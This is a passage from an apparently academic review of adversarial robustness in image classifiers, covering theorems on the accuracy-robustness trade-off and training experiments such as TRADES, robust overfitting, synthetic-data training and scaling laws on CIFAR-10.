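When classes are this far apart, a simple rule that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member is both accurate and robust. Suppose every cat is at least 2r from every dog, and an attacker moves a cat picture by less than r. The altered picture is still within r of the original cat and more than r from any dog, so the rule still classifies it correctly. Yang and colleagues expressed this in terms of the Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much a function's output can change per unit change of its input. A classifier is robust if its scores change slowly around each image and the right class leads by enough. No such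 rule works for the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, because the Gaussian features of the two classes overlap and the first feature sometimes indicates the wrong class.

This reply is weakest where it generalizes from images in a dataset to all possible images. "Every cat" in the proof includes cat pictures that nobody has taken yet. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution, but they argue that close pairs must be rare because the test sets contain none.

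That inference is weaker than it looks, because almost any finite sample in thousands of dimensions will appear separated. Two images of random noise almost certainly differ a great deal in at least one of their 3,072 numbers, so noise images with coin-flip labels would appear separated too. So would samples from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, for which no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Among 50,000 examples drawn with the numbers used above, the closest pair with opposite labels would still differ by about 4 in some feature, while 2ε is only 0.12. The measurements do show that some classifier is accurate and robust on these particular images, but memorising the images would be enough to achieve that.

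A better reason to expect an accurate and robust classifier to exist is that people can usually still recognise the attacked images. But even if one exists, we may not know how to learn it from samples. The nearest-class rule requires every possible cat and dog image, and a training set contains only some of them, so a test image that is far from every dog in the training set may also be far from every cat in it.

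The networks that Yang and colleagues trained had this difficulty with new images. One adversarially trained network withstood PGD on about 93% of CIFAR-10 training images but only 43.5% of test images. For another network, adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced the gap between training and test images from 43 points to 26 and raised robust accuracy on test images from 48.6% to 52.3%. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off comes from current methods and is not inherent, and they suggested redesigning other parts of the process, including the architecture.

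### How many training images robustness needs

A large gap between training and test accuracy suggests a shortage of data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, even for a very simple problem. In their problem, two classes form Gaussian clouds centred on θ and −θ, where θ is an unknown list of d numbers, each typically about 1 in size. The noise on each number is larger, of order d^¼. A single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. Against an ℓ∞ attacker with a fixed budget ε, the number of examples needed grows roughly as ε²√d, and no learning algorithm can beat this by more than a logarithmic factor.

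One example gives a poor estimate of each number in θ, but on clean inputs the errors mostly cancel when the classifier adds up thousands of terms. They do not cancel under attack, because the attacker gains from the size of every weight, and a weight that is mostly noise helps the attack as much as an accurate one of the same size.

The proof for all learning algorithms uses a single attack. With too few training examples, the best estimate of θ has no entry larger than ε, so the attacker can subtract the estimate from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other. Given the training data, both classes are then centred on zero and indistinguishable, so any classifier is wrong about half the time.

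A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so √d is about 55. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so 55 is not an estimate of how many times more photographs are needed. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) notes that later work extended the √d difference from ℓ∞ to other ways of measuring the budget.

This bound covers every architecture, but only because θ has no pattern that a designer could know in advance. Photographs do have patterns, so a network designed around one of them starts with information that the learner in the proof lacks. A second construction by Schmidt and colleagues shows how much such information can help. Every input number is −1 or +1, and each matches a template for the input's class slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for clean accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more to be robust. But a classifier that first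 rounds each number to −1 or +1 needs only one example for both, because rounding removes any change smaller than 1.

They tested the idea on real images by replacing a network's first layer with a fixed thresholding layer. On MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, the network needed significantly fewer examples to become robust, even though the fixed layer only reduced what the network could represent. On CIFAR-10, thresholding made no significant difference. An architectural change can therefore substitute for extra training examples if it suits the images, but nobody has an equally simple operation that suits colour photographs.

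### How many parameters robustness needs

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a similar result about the size of the model. Suppose a model with m parameters fits n training examples of d numbers each, and fits them more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. Its Lipschitz constant must then be at least about

√(nd/m)

A small model that fits its data this well must therefore change steeply somewhere, which leaves room for adversarial examples.

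The proof is a counting argument. It starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before seeing the data. In many high-dimensional distributions, a function that changes slowly takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, a property related to isoperimetry. The chance that such a function fits all n labels, when the labels are partly random, is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with m parameters contains roughly exp(m) noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For one of them to have a fair chance of fitting, m must be at least nd/L², and rearranging gives the formula.

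CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. Ignoring constant factors, a model with 154 million parameters could have a Lipschitz constant as low as about 1, while one with a quarter as many would have a constant of at least 2. A model with 50,000 parameters, one for each image, would have a constant of at least 55. The bound is nearly the best possible, because a function made of one smooth bump around each training example achieves a Lipschitz constant of order 1 with n(d + 1) parameters.

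Several conditions limit what this means for image classifiers. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry or be a mixture of distributions that do. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that without this assumption the available bound on the chance of a fit is weaker for functions with moderate Lipschitz constants. The labels must contain real noise, since otherwise a small smooth function might fit them perfectly. The parameters must not be enormous, and the model's output must vary smoothly with them. The theorem also concerns fitting numerical targets under ℓ2 distance and does not directly address robust accuracy on new images. Bubeck and Sellke left open the case of two-layer networks with unrestricted weights, which *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) studies another class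 of input distributions.

Under these conditions, the lower limit depends on the number of parameters and not on their arrangement, so a new architecture of the same size has the same limit. Training a small network to copy a large one does not avoid this limit, but stopping training before the network starts to fit the noise could avoid it.

Bubeck and Sellke also made an estimate for ImageNet, which they called highly speculative. They guessed that the images' effective dimension is about a hundredth of the number of pixel values in each image, and concluded that a good robust model would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robust networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. The result depends almost entirely on that guess. They also cite an estimate of about 40 effective dimensions, which with 14 million images would give only 560 million parameters. In 2024 a model with one billion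 parameters reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet. The law is a good reason to expect larger networks to be more robust, but the figure of 10 billion is not a reliable estimate of how large they must be.

### When a robust classifier exists but is enormous

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, assumed that classes are well separated and asked how large a network must be to classify examples correctly under attack. A network with about N × d parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can do this for all N training examples, where d is the input dimension. For new examples, the number of parameters needed can grow exponentially with d, even when a flat plane separates the two classes perfectly.

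The construction starts from a grid. In an example with 11 coordinates, the first ten can each take ten values spaced 0.1 apart, which gives 10 billion grid points. Each point gets an arbitrary label. The last coordinate is 0.5 plus a tiny amount for one label and 0.5 minus the same amount for the other, so a classifier that uses only that coordinate is always right. The classes are also well separated, since different grid points are at least 0.1 apart.

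An attacker with a budget just under 0.05 cannot move one grid point onto another, but can erase the tiny difference in the last coordinate. Because the grid points' labels are arbitrary, a robust classifier then needs something like a table with 10 billion entries, one for each grid point. The proof uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points to which a model can assign every possible combination of labels. For common networks, the VC dimension grows only polynomially with the number of parameters, so an exponentially long table requires exponentially many parameters. Yang and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists, but no network of practical size can represent it. It would also be impossible to learn from a modest sample, since the labels of some grid points can't be used to predict the others.

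The bound applies to any model whose VC dimension grows polynomially with its size, which includes most architectures anyone is likely to propose. Li and colleagues therefore conjectured that low robust accuracy on test images comes from the limited expressive power of practical networks, not from a fault in training algorithms. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about ordinary training: if robust features are complex, a network that minimises its training error will fit simple features and neglect the robust ones.

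This is a worst-case result. Some separated classes are this hard, but photographs do not have arbitrary labels at neighbouring grid points. Images probably vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Li and colleagues showed that if the data lie on a smooth surface with k dimensions, a network of size roughly exponential in k is enough, and some cases need exponential size in k. For MNIST, k may be only about 10. The upper bound assumes that attacked images stay on the surface, but a real attacker can move them off it. Record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 44% to almost 74% with networks of ordinary size, so the exponential bound cannot have been what limited the earlier networks.

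### A trade-off caused by finite data

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed that robust training can reduce clean accuracy even when a perfect robust predictor exists, the model can represent it, and every training label is correct. The setting is linear regression with more weights than training examples. Many sets of weights fit the data, and the learner picks the one with the smallest norm.

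They give a small example with three weights. The only training input is (0, 0, 1), which reveals the third weight and nothing about the first two, so the learner sets those to zero. If their true values are 1 and 0, the first is wrong by 1 and the second is exactly right. Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct target reveals that the first two weights sum to 1. The shortest solution divides the sum equally, so both weights become 0.5. The first has improved, but the second, which was right by luck, is now wrong.

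Whether this helps or hurts depends on the inputs the model receives. Suppose the first feature has an average squared size of 1 and the second 10. The extra example then raises the expected squared error from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75, even though the information it adds is true. Enough data would determine all the weights and eliminate the problem.

Adversarial training adds altered copies of the training images. These teach the model how to behave close to those images, but it can then extrapolate badly to inputs further away. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with a staircase function. With a few training points, the learner fits a straight line that stays close to the staircase overall. When it must also fit altered copies of those points, it follows the individual steps where inputs are common, but loses the overall trend and is badly wrong where inputs are rare.

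The harm comes from a mismatch between the learner's bias toward small weights and the structure of the data. If every direction in the input mattered equally, the extra examples could never raise the clean error in this setting. This gives architecture a clearer role than most of the other proofs do, because much of a network's bias toward particular solutions that fit its data comes from its design. However, the theorem does not extend to deep networks or show how to find a better bias.

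Extra unlabelled data can also remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness, at least in a linear setting. Raghunathan and colleagues analysed robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels extra inputs and a second model then trains robustly on both the original and the newly labelled data. They proved that in their linear setting, with unlimited unlabelled inputs, the second model's clean error is no higher than the first model's and its robust error equals its clean error.

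With more training data, the drop in clean accuracy should shrink if the finite-data account is right, but persist if the conflict lies in the distribution, as in the construction of Tsipras and colleagues. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop shrank on CIFAR-10 as they increased the number of labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues had found what looks like the reverse, most clearly on MNIST, where adversarial training improved clean accuracy when examples were scarce and reduced it when they were plentiful. Raghunathan and colleagues describe concurrent work by Min and colleagues, who proved for a simple model that under a weak attack the drop first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero, whereas under a strong enough attack it never disappears. The two findings may therefore be compatible, with the experiments sampling different parts of the same curve.

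### The same pictures with different pixel values

Achievable robustness also depends on how the inputs are encoded. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, pointed out that any reversible transformation of the inputs leaves the best possible clean accuracy unchanged, since a classifier can undo the transformation first. The best possible robust accuracy can change, because the transformation can alter which inputs lie within ε of each other.

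Suppose inputs are spread evenly over all combinations of d numbers between 0 and 1, and an attacker can change each number by at most ε. If the label depends only on whether the first number exceeds 0.5, an attack succeeds only when that number is within ε of 0.5. This is true of a fraction 2ε of inputs, or about 6% when ε is 8/255. If the inputs are rearranged so that the label depends on whether the sum of all the numbers exceeds d/2, a perfect clean classifier still exists, but the attacker can now change the sum by shifting every number at once. With 3,072 numbers and the same ε, the formula of Ding and colleagues implies that the attack succeeds on at least 92% of inputs.

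They found a similar effect in real images. They "saturated" CIFAR-10 to varying degrees by pushing each colour value towards 0 or 1, which leaves the pictures recognisable, and trained new networks on each version. Ordinary networks kept almost all their accuracy up to a fairly high level of saturation. Over the same range, the gap between clean and robust accuracy in adversarially trained networks shrank from 42 points to 0.3, as robust accuracy rose from 43.2% to 79.7% and clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%.

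Ding and colleagues replaced each image in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothes, with a black-and-white drawing of its edges. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 88.3%, so the task had become harder. But the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy rose from 81.2% to 87.2%, and its robust accuracy rose from 65.3% to 86.6%.

Ding and colleagues found that greater distance between classes went along with robustness but did not fully explain it. Versions of MNIST with the same average distance between classes still differed by several points in how well networks resisted attack. Ding and colleagues also ruled out the explanation that saturated images simply leave the attacker less room before a pixel reaches 0 or 1.

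Starting a network with a layer that saturates its input would not reproduce the result, because the attacker in these experiments altered the images after saturation. An attacker who alters the image before it reaches the layer can exploit the saturation. At the level that gave 79.7%, the layer leaves a mid-grey value of 0.5 unchanged, but if the attacker first raises that value by 8/255, the layer turns it into about 0.85, making the change eleven times larger. Thresholding helped on MNIST because few of its pixels are mid-grey.

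### A theorem for vision transformers

Most of these proofs concern linear models or do not distinguish between network architectures. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead analyses a simplified version of a modern architecture, the vision transformer. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention to weight each patch's influence on the result. The simplified model has one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer.

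Each image in the simplified data has one patch containing a signal, which is one of two perpendicular vectors of equal length, depending on the class. The remaining patches contain Gaussian noise unrelated to the label. The attacker may change each patch by up to τ in ℓ2 norm. Gradient descent trains the model against the worst permitted change, which is computed exactly at each step. The theorem also requires a very high-dimensional model, few patches, a small learning rate and small random starting weights.

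The outcome depends on the size of τ relative to the signal's length. If τ is smaller than the signal's length by a logarithmic factor, attention learns to pick out the signal patch much as it would in ordinary training, provided that the number of training images times the square of the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds some constant. If τ is moderate, up to a constant fraction of the signal's length, the attack cancels what attention would have learned. Every patch keeps nearly equal influence, and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It can still succeed, but this requires a stronger signal or more images, and the number of training steps increases by a factor equal to the number of patches.

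In both cases the model fits its training set almost perfectly under attack and still does well on new images. If the clean error is at most exp(−A), where A grows with the signal-to-noise ratio, then the robust error is at most

exp(−A(1 − τ/signal length)²)

For instance, if the bound on the clean error is one in 100 million, an attack with half the signal's length would raise the bound to one in 100.

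Once τ equals the signal's length, no classifier can have a robust error below 25%. The two signals are perpendicular, so when τ is 0.71 times their length, an attacker can already move both to the midpoint between them, where the classes are identical. The guarantee can only apply when τ is smaller than that.

In this setting, then, an adversarially trained transformer loses almost no clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy is almost as high as its clean accuracy. The choice of data explains much of this. The construction of Tsipras and colleagues contains thousands of weak features that are useful until someone attacks them. Here, everything outside the signal patch is useless even without an attack, so robust training has no useful features to give up. Zhang and colleagues also ran experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, rescaling the images and adding noise to control the signal-to-noise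 ratio. Accuracy depended on that ratio and the number of images as the theorem predicts. The collapse of attention at moderate perturbation budgets is probably the part of the theorem most relevant to architecture, because it suggests that adversarial training can switch off the component that distinguishes a transformer from a simpler model.

### From constructed distributions to photographs

A proof about a constructed distribution shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but photographs may not share the property that makes them conflict. The scores of the record CIFAR-10 network (93.68% clean, 73.71% robust) allow a rough check. In the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, these scores would lie exactly on the theoretical limit if the first feature matched the label with probability 0.921. But a classifier that used only that feature would then score 92.1% on both measures,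 gaining 18 points of robust accuracy while losing 1.6 points of clean accuracy. Nobody has found such a trade-off on CIFAR-10. An unavoidable conflict of this kind might explain a loss of a few points of clean accuracy, but it could hardly explain a twenty-point gap between the clean and robust accuracy of a single model.

The record results on CIFAR-10 also count against a hard limit so far. Some advances gained robust accuracy by losing clean accuracy, but the record network of 2024 beats the one of 2017 on both, so the earlier network was not at a limit and something else was holding it back. Limited data and limited network size are both plausible explanations. The theorems about them are at least consistent with this, although their constants are unknown or they cover extreme cases.

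Experiments have found predictive but easily reversed patterns in CIFAR-10, as Tsipras and colleagues assumed. No proof shows how much accuracy depends on these patterns. The constructions use independent weak features, class centres with no pattern, or arbitrary labels on a grid, and each of these choices removes regularities that a well-designed network could use.

A large conflict between accuracy and robustness would be unavoidable on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 only if a sizeable share of its pictures were within 16 brightness steps, in every one of their 3,072 values, of plausible pictures from another class. Whether they are depends on what the pictures in between look like and whether people would still give them the original label, so measuring distances between the images in the dataset can't settle it.

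## Training experiments with new objectives, more data and more compute

Adversarially trained networks do much worse on attacked test images than on attacked training images, and training for longer can widen the gap. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD for 200 epochs (passes through the training set). Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the learning rate dropped to a tenth of its starting value at epoch 100. By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%, while the loss on attacked training images was still falling. They called this decline robust overfitting.

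Clean accuracy hardly changed over the same period, so the within-model gap grew from 29.3 points to 38.0. The same happened to varying degrees on the other datasets.

| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy at peak (%) | Robust accuracy at end (%) | Clean accuracy at peak (%) | Clean accuracy at end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
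| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 88.7 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 63.0 | 49.5 |

The ImageNet figures come from further training of an existing robust model. They fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch, and clean accuracy also fell, so the problem was probably more general than robust overfitting.

Training and testing used the same attack, so a weak training attack doesn't explain the decline. Network size doesn't explain it either. Rice and colleagues trained WideResNets of many widths and found robust overfitting in all of them, although the wider networks reached higher peak robust accuracy on new images.

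The simplest remedy for overfitting is to stop training when robust accuracy peaks, and 1,000 held-out images are enough to find that point. Stopping there gave a robust accuracy of 53.1% on a smaller network, a ResNet-18. Training to the end with the usual remedies for overfitting gave lower robust accuracy: 44.8% and 47.0% with two kinds of penalty on large weights, 51.2% with cutout (which blanks out part of each image) and 50.9% with mixup (which blends pairs of images).

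### How much of the gap is a failure to generalise

Early stopping removes about nine of the 38 points in the CIFAR-10 example, but the generalisation gap is much larger. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, one network's robust accuracy was about 50 points lower on test images than on training images, so most of its errors on attacked test images came from a failure to generalise.

Better training might not recover all 50 points, because a network can memorise its training images even if no rule would work on new ones. Comparing results on training and test images shows where the errors occur, but finding out how many are avoidable requires experiments that change the objective, the data or the amount of compute.

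### TRADES and its weight

The best-known alternative to the plain objective is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived from a simple identity. An image counts against robust accuracy either because the network gets it wrong to begin with, or because the network gets it right but a permitted change carries it across the decision boundary. TRADES gives each kind of error its own term:

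L(f(x), y) + β × max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the network's output for the clean image, y is the label, and x′ is any altered image within the budget. The left term rewards the correct answer on the clean image, and the right term penalises any change in the output under attack. The weight β sets the strength of that penalty.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict by dividing a line into strips of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that learns every strip is always right on clean points and always wrong under attack, since an attacker can push any point into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that gives every point the same label is right half the time, with or without an attack. A small β leads to the first classifier and a large β to the second.

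On CIFAR-10 the effect of β is more gradual. These are their results for a ResNet-18 under 20-step PGD:

| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Within-model gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 64.78 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 42.33 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 37.00 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 31.08 |

Raising β increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy, and the loss per point gained grows steeply. Going from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.3, while going from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by only 6.0 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5.3. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 4.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

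Most of the improvement that TRADES seemed to make to the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy came from when training stopped, not from the new loss. With a larger network and β set to 6, TRADES reached 56.6% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. But Rice and colleagues found that plain adversarial training reached 57.7% against the same attack when stopped at its peak, and that TRADES fell to 49.4% when run to the end. The released TRADES code stops one epoch after the learning rate drops, which is close to the best moment.

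### Giving the attacker a different goal

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the usual objective contains a mistake. The paper is also a chapter of Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. The aim of training is to reduce classification errors, but the number of errors changes in jumps, so gradient methods can't optimize it directly. Researchers replace it with cross-entropy, a smooth loss that is an upper bound on the error, up to a constant factor. The trainer can soundly minimize this bound, because lowering it also limits the errors, but an attacker who maximizes it may raise the bound without causing any new errors.

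An attacker who maximises cross-entropy may choose an output that leaves the network's answer right over one that makes it wrong. For example, suppose an attack on a ten-class network can produce either of two outputs. The first gives the right label a probability of 0.11 and no other label more than 0.10, so the answer is still right, but the cross-entropy is about 2.2. The second gives the right label 0.49 and a wrong label 0.51, so the answer is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only about 0.7.

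Robey and colleagues therefore give the attacker and the trainer different goals. The attacker takes each wrong class in turn, looks for the change to the image that most increases that class's score relative to the right class's score, and keeps the most successful of these changes. If no change gives a wrong class a higher score than the right one, no adversarial example exists for that image. The trainer then lowers the cross-entropy on the altered image as usual. On CIFAR-10 this method takes much more compute, because it requires nine attacks per image instead of one.

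As an attack the method works well. With 30 steps it came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine leading networks. As a training method it also seems to prevent robust overfitting. Under 40-step PGD, a plainly trained ResNet-18 fell from 45.9% at its best to 39.5% at the end of training, while one trained by the new method went from 45.2% to 45.0%. (The size of the effect is uncertain, since under APGD, which should be the stronger attack, the plain network fell by less than two points.)

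Correcting the attacker's goal did not narrow the gap, which suggests that the wrong goal was not a main cause. Compared with plain training at its best checkpoint, the new method raised clean accuracy from 83.71% to 85.37% and left robust accuracy under APGD at 44.3%. Users benefit from the higher clean accuracy, but the gap within the model widens slightly. Changing the number of attack steps again traded clean accuracy for robust accuracy. Five steps gave 87.02% clean and 41.44% robust accuracy, and twenty gave 82.11% and 45.27%.

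### Robust Alignment

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, singled out training images that the network classifies correctly but whose classification an attack can change with a tenth of the normal budget. Weakening or removing the training attack on these images barely changed robust accuracy, and a suitable weak attack improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the remaining images seriously reduced robustness.

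They conclude that full-strength attacks on the vulnerable images add noise to the decision boundary without teaching the network anything that generalizes to new images. Alternatively, these images may be too few, or too close to impossible to defend, for how training handles them to matter much.

The method applies a weaker attack to the vulnerable images and adds a new term to the loss. The trainer makes two varied copies of an image, for instance by cropping, attacks both, and blends the results. The new term encourages the network's output for this blend to match the same blend of its outputs for the two unattacked copies. This is meant to make the network's internal representation change gradually as the image changes, so long as the label stays the same.

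The table puts these objectives side by side for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Only rows with the same test attack are comparable.

| Training method | Test attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, by Robey and colleagues | APGD | 83.71 | 44.36 | 39.35 |
| Non-zero-sum | APGD | 85.37 | 44.32 | 41.05 |
| Plain, by Wang and colleagues | AutoAttack | 82.92 | 46.74 | 36.18 |
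| TRADES | AutoAttack | 79.67 | 47.62 | 32.05 |
| Robust Alignment | AutoAttack | 83.69 | 47.94 | 35.75 |

Robust Alignment improves clean accuracy by 0.8 points and robust accuracy by 1.2 points over plain training. TRADES improves robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy, and that loss is why it has the smallest gap. On a WideResNet-28-10, Robust Alignment's robust gain shrinks to 0.8 points, and its clean gain shrinks to 0.05 points, which is well within the variation between runs.

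Wang and colleagues also added their method to ReBAT, a strong recent training scheme, and compared the combination with eleven other methods on a similar small network. The combination reached 82.76% clean and 51.65% robust accuracy, against 82.09% and 50.72% for ReBAT alone. Its robust accuracy was the highest in the comparison, but some methods had higher clean accuracy, including one with 84.06% clean and 49.82% robust. The combination's gap between clean and robust accuracy was 31.1 points, only 0.3 points smaller than ReBAT's.

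Other researchers have kept the loss unchanged and trained only some of the weights. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, found that 5% of the parameters in a vision transformer received 67.7% of the total gradient during adversarial training. Updating only such parameters used less memory than full training and gave similar, sometimes higher, robust accuracy. They suggest that robustness lies in this small subset. When they set those parameters to zero in a trained network, robust accuracy fell from 43.6% to 3.7%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 85.0% to 29.8%. The parameters clearly matter to the whole network, so the test is weak evidence that they serve robustness in particular. In October 2026 the paper still described the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy as persistent.

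### More images

Extra images have helped more than any of these objectives, and they don't need human labels because robust self-training uses an ordinary classifier to label them. TRADES suits this approach because its term that penalises changes under attack doesn't use the label. In the version that Raghunathan and colleagues describe, the robust network also learns to match the ordinary classifier's prediction for each unlabelled image when given an attacked copy of that image.

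Rice and colleagues added 500,000 such images to CIFAR-10's 50,000. The peak robust accuracy of their ResNet-18 rose from 53.3% to 59.8%, and this was the only remedy they tried that clearly improved on early stopping. They still had to choose when to stop, because robust accuracy fluctuated by several points late in training and averaged 52.9% over the last five epochs.

Synthetic images have since replaced photographs as extra training data. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic images, and it can produce as many as the trainer wants. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* showed that the quality of the generator matters. Earlier leading networks used images from an older diffusion model, DDPM. With 50 million images from a newer one, EDM, a WideResNet-70-16 gained 4.51 points in clean accuracy and 4.58 points in robust accuracy over the best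 comparable network. Adding the synthetic images did not make each epoch take longer.

Better images raised clean and robust accuracy by almost the same amount, so the within-model gap shrank by less than a tenth of a point. Under the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the same architecture gained 3.13 points in clean accuracy and 4.44 in robust accuracy, which narrowed the gap by 1.31 points.

Synthetic images help the classifier, which is surprising because the EDM generator learned only from CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training photographs and so adds no new observations. The gain must come from regularities in those photographs and from the generator's built-in tendencies in how it interpolates between them. The classifier therefore generalised poorly partly because it had not extracted all the information in its training data. A classifier with a different design might extract more of that information, but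 these experiments do not show how to build one.

### Scaling laws for robust accuracy

To measure how much larger networks and more synthetic images could improve robustness, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on images from seven generators. Each run used 5 million to 100 million images and showed the network nearly all of them only once. All the runs used TRADES with β = 5 and a ten-step training attack.

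They measured the quality of each generator by its FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and a perfect generator would score zero. The scores ranged from 35.54, for a diffusion model that took only five steps per image, to 1.65.

They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

loss = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

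N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. (The exponent β has nothing to do with the weight in TRADES.) A/N^α is the part of the loss that a larger network would remove, and B′/D^β the part that more images would remove. E′ is the floor that remains however large both become. With their fitted values, the formula is

loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + B′/D^0.23 + E′

B′ = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28

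E′ = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

A worse generator raises the floor, so images of poor quality limit the network even in unlimited supply. To turn a loss into an accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

Their record network is a good test of the formula. It has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million synthetic images, counting repeats, with an FID of about 1.7. The formula attributes a loss of roughly 0.06 to limited size, 0.08 to limited data and 0.56 to the floor. The total of 0.70 corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 74%, and the network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack. The agreement is slightly weaker than it looks, because the line predicts accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to give a figure about a point higher than AutoAttack.

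The floor accounts for most of the loss. Removing both other terms would raise accuracy by only about ten points, so the formula implies a ceiling near 84% with the best generator in the study. The predicted plateau near 90% applies only to a hypothetical generator with an FID of zero, which would lower the floor to 0.48 and raise accuracy to 89.8%.

At ordinary compute budgets, the scaling laws led to improvements. They implied that the 2023 record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same training compute to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger network, and its clean accuracy was only 0.14 points lower. Another network, trained only on synthetic images and shown each one once, reached 71.7% robust accuracy.

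With good generated images, the best use of extra compute is to increase the number of parameters and images at about the same rate. With the worst generator, a larger share should go to the network, since more bad images add little. A smaller network, which takes less compute to run, is also an option. Halving the size requires only about 10% more training compute if the network is trained on enough additional images.

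### How far to trust the extrapolation

By the formula, ten times the compute of the record network would add only about 2.4 points of accuracy if the generator stayed the same. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human accuracy, which they put at around 90% based on their own small study, would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations. That would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years. The estimate assumes an unlimited supply of perfect synthetic images, and it extrapolates by a factor of roughly 700 million from the record network, which took about 1.4 × 10^21 operations.

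There is some reason to trust the scaling laws for short extrapolations. They correctly predicted the losses of networks trained on images from two generators not used in the fit, and settings chosen using the laws produced a new record. The plateau is much less certain, for several reasons.

Bartoldson and colleagues built the floor into their formula as an assumption. They also tried a simple power law with no floor, fitted to the lowest loss achieved at each level of compute. For images with an FID of 1.76, the power law predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10^25 operations, which is 7,000 times the record's compute. The formula with the floor predicts 0.61, and a third, more elaborate version predicts 0.63. These losses correspond to accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79% on the straight line from loss to accuracy. The power law's predicted loss is below the floors of the other two, which are 0.56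 and 0.55. Bartoldson and colleagues stress that all three approaches lead to similar conclusions. That is roughly true of how to divide compute between network and data, but the predicted accuracies differ by almost ten points.

The two formulas with a floor give plateaus of 89.8% and 86.8% for a perfect generator. Both numbers also depend on the straight line relating accuracy to loss. That line gives 100% accuracy at a loss of 0.34 and 126% at a loss of zero, so it must bend somewhere below the losses observed so far. If it flattens early, the plateau is lower than 90%.

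The estimated compute needed to get close to a plateau also depends heavily on the target accuracy. With the published constants, 10^30 operations bring a network trained on a perfect generator's data to about 88.7%. Accepting one point less would cut the required compute by a factor of about 300. The estimate is therefore best read as evidence that brute force is hopeless, and its exact exponent means little.

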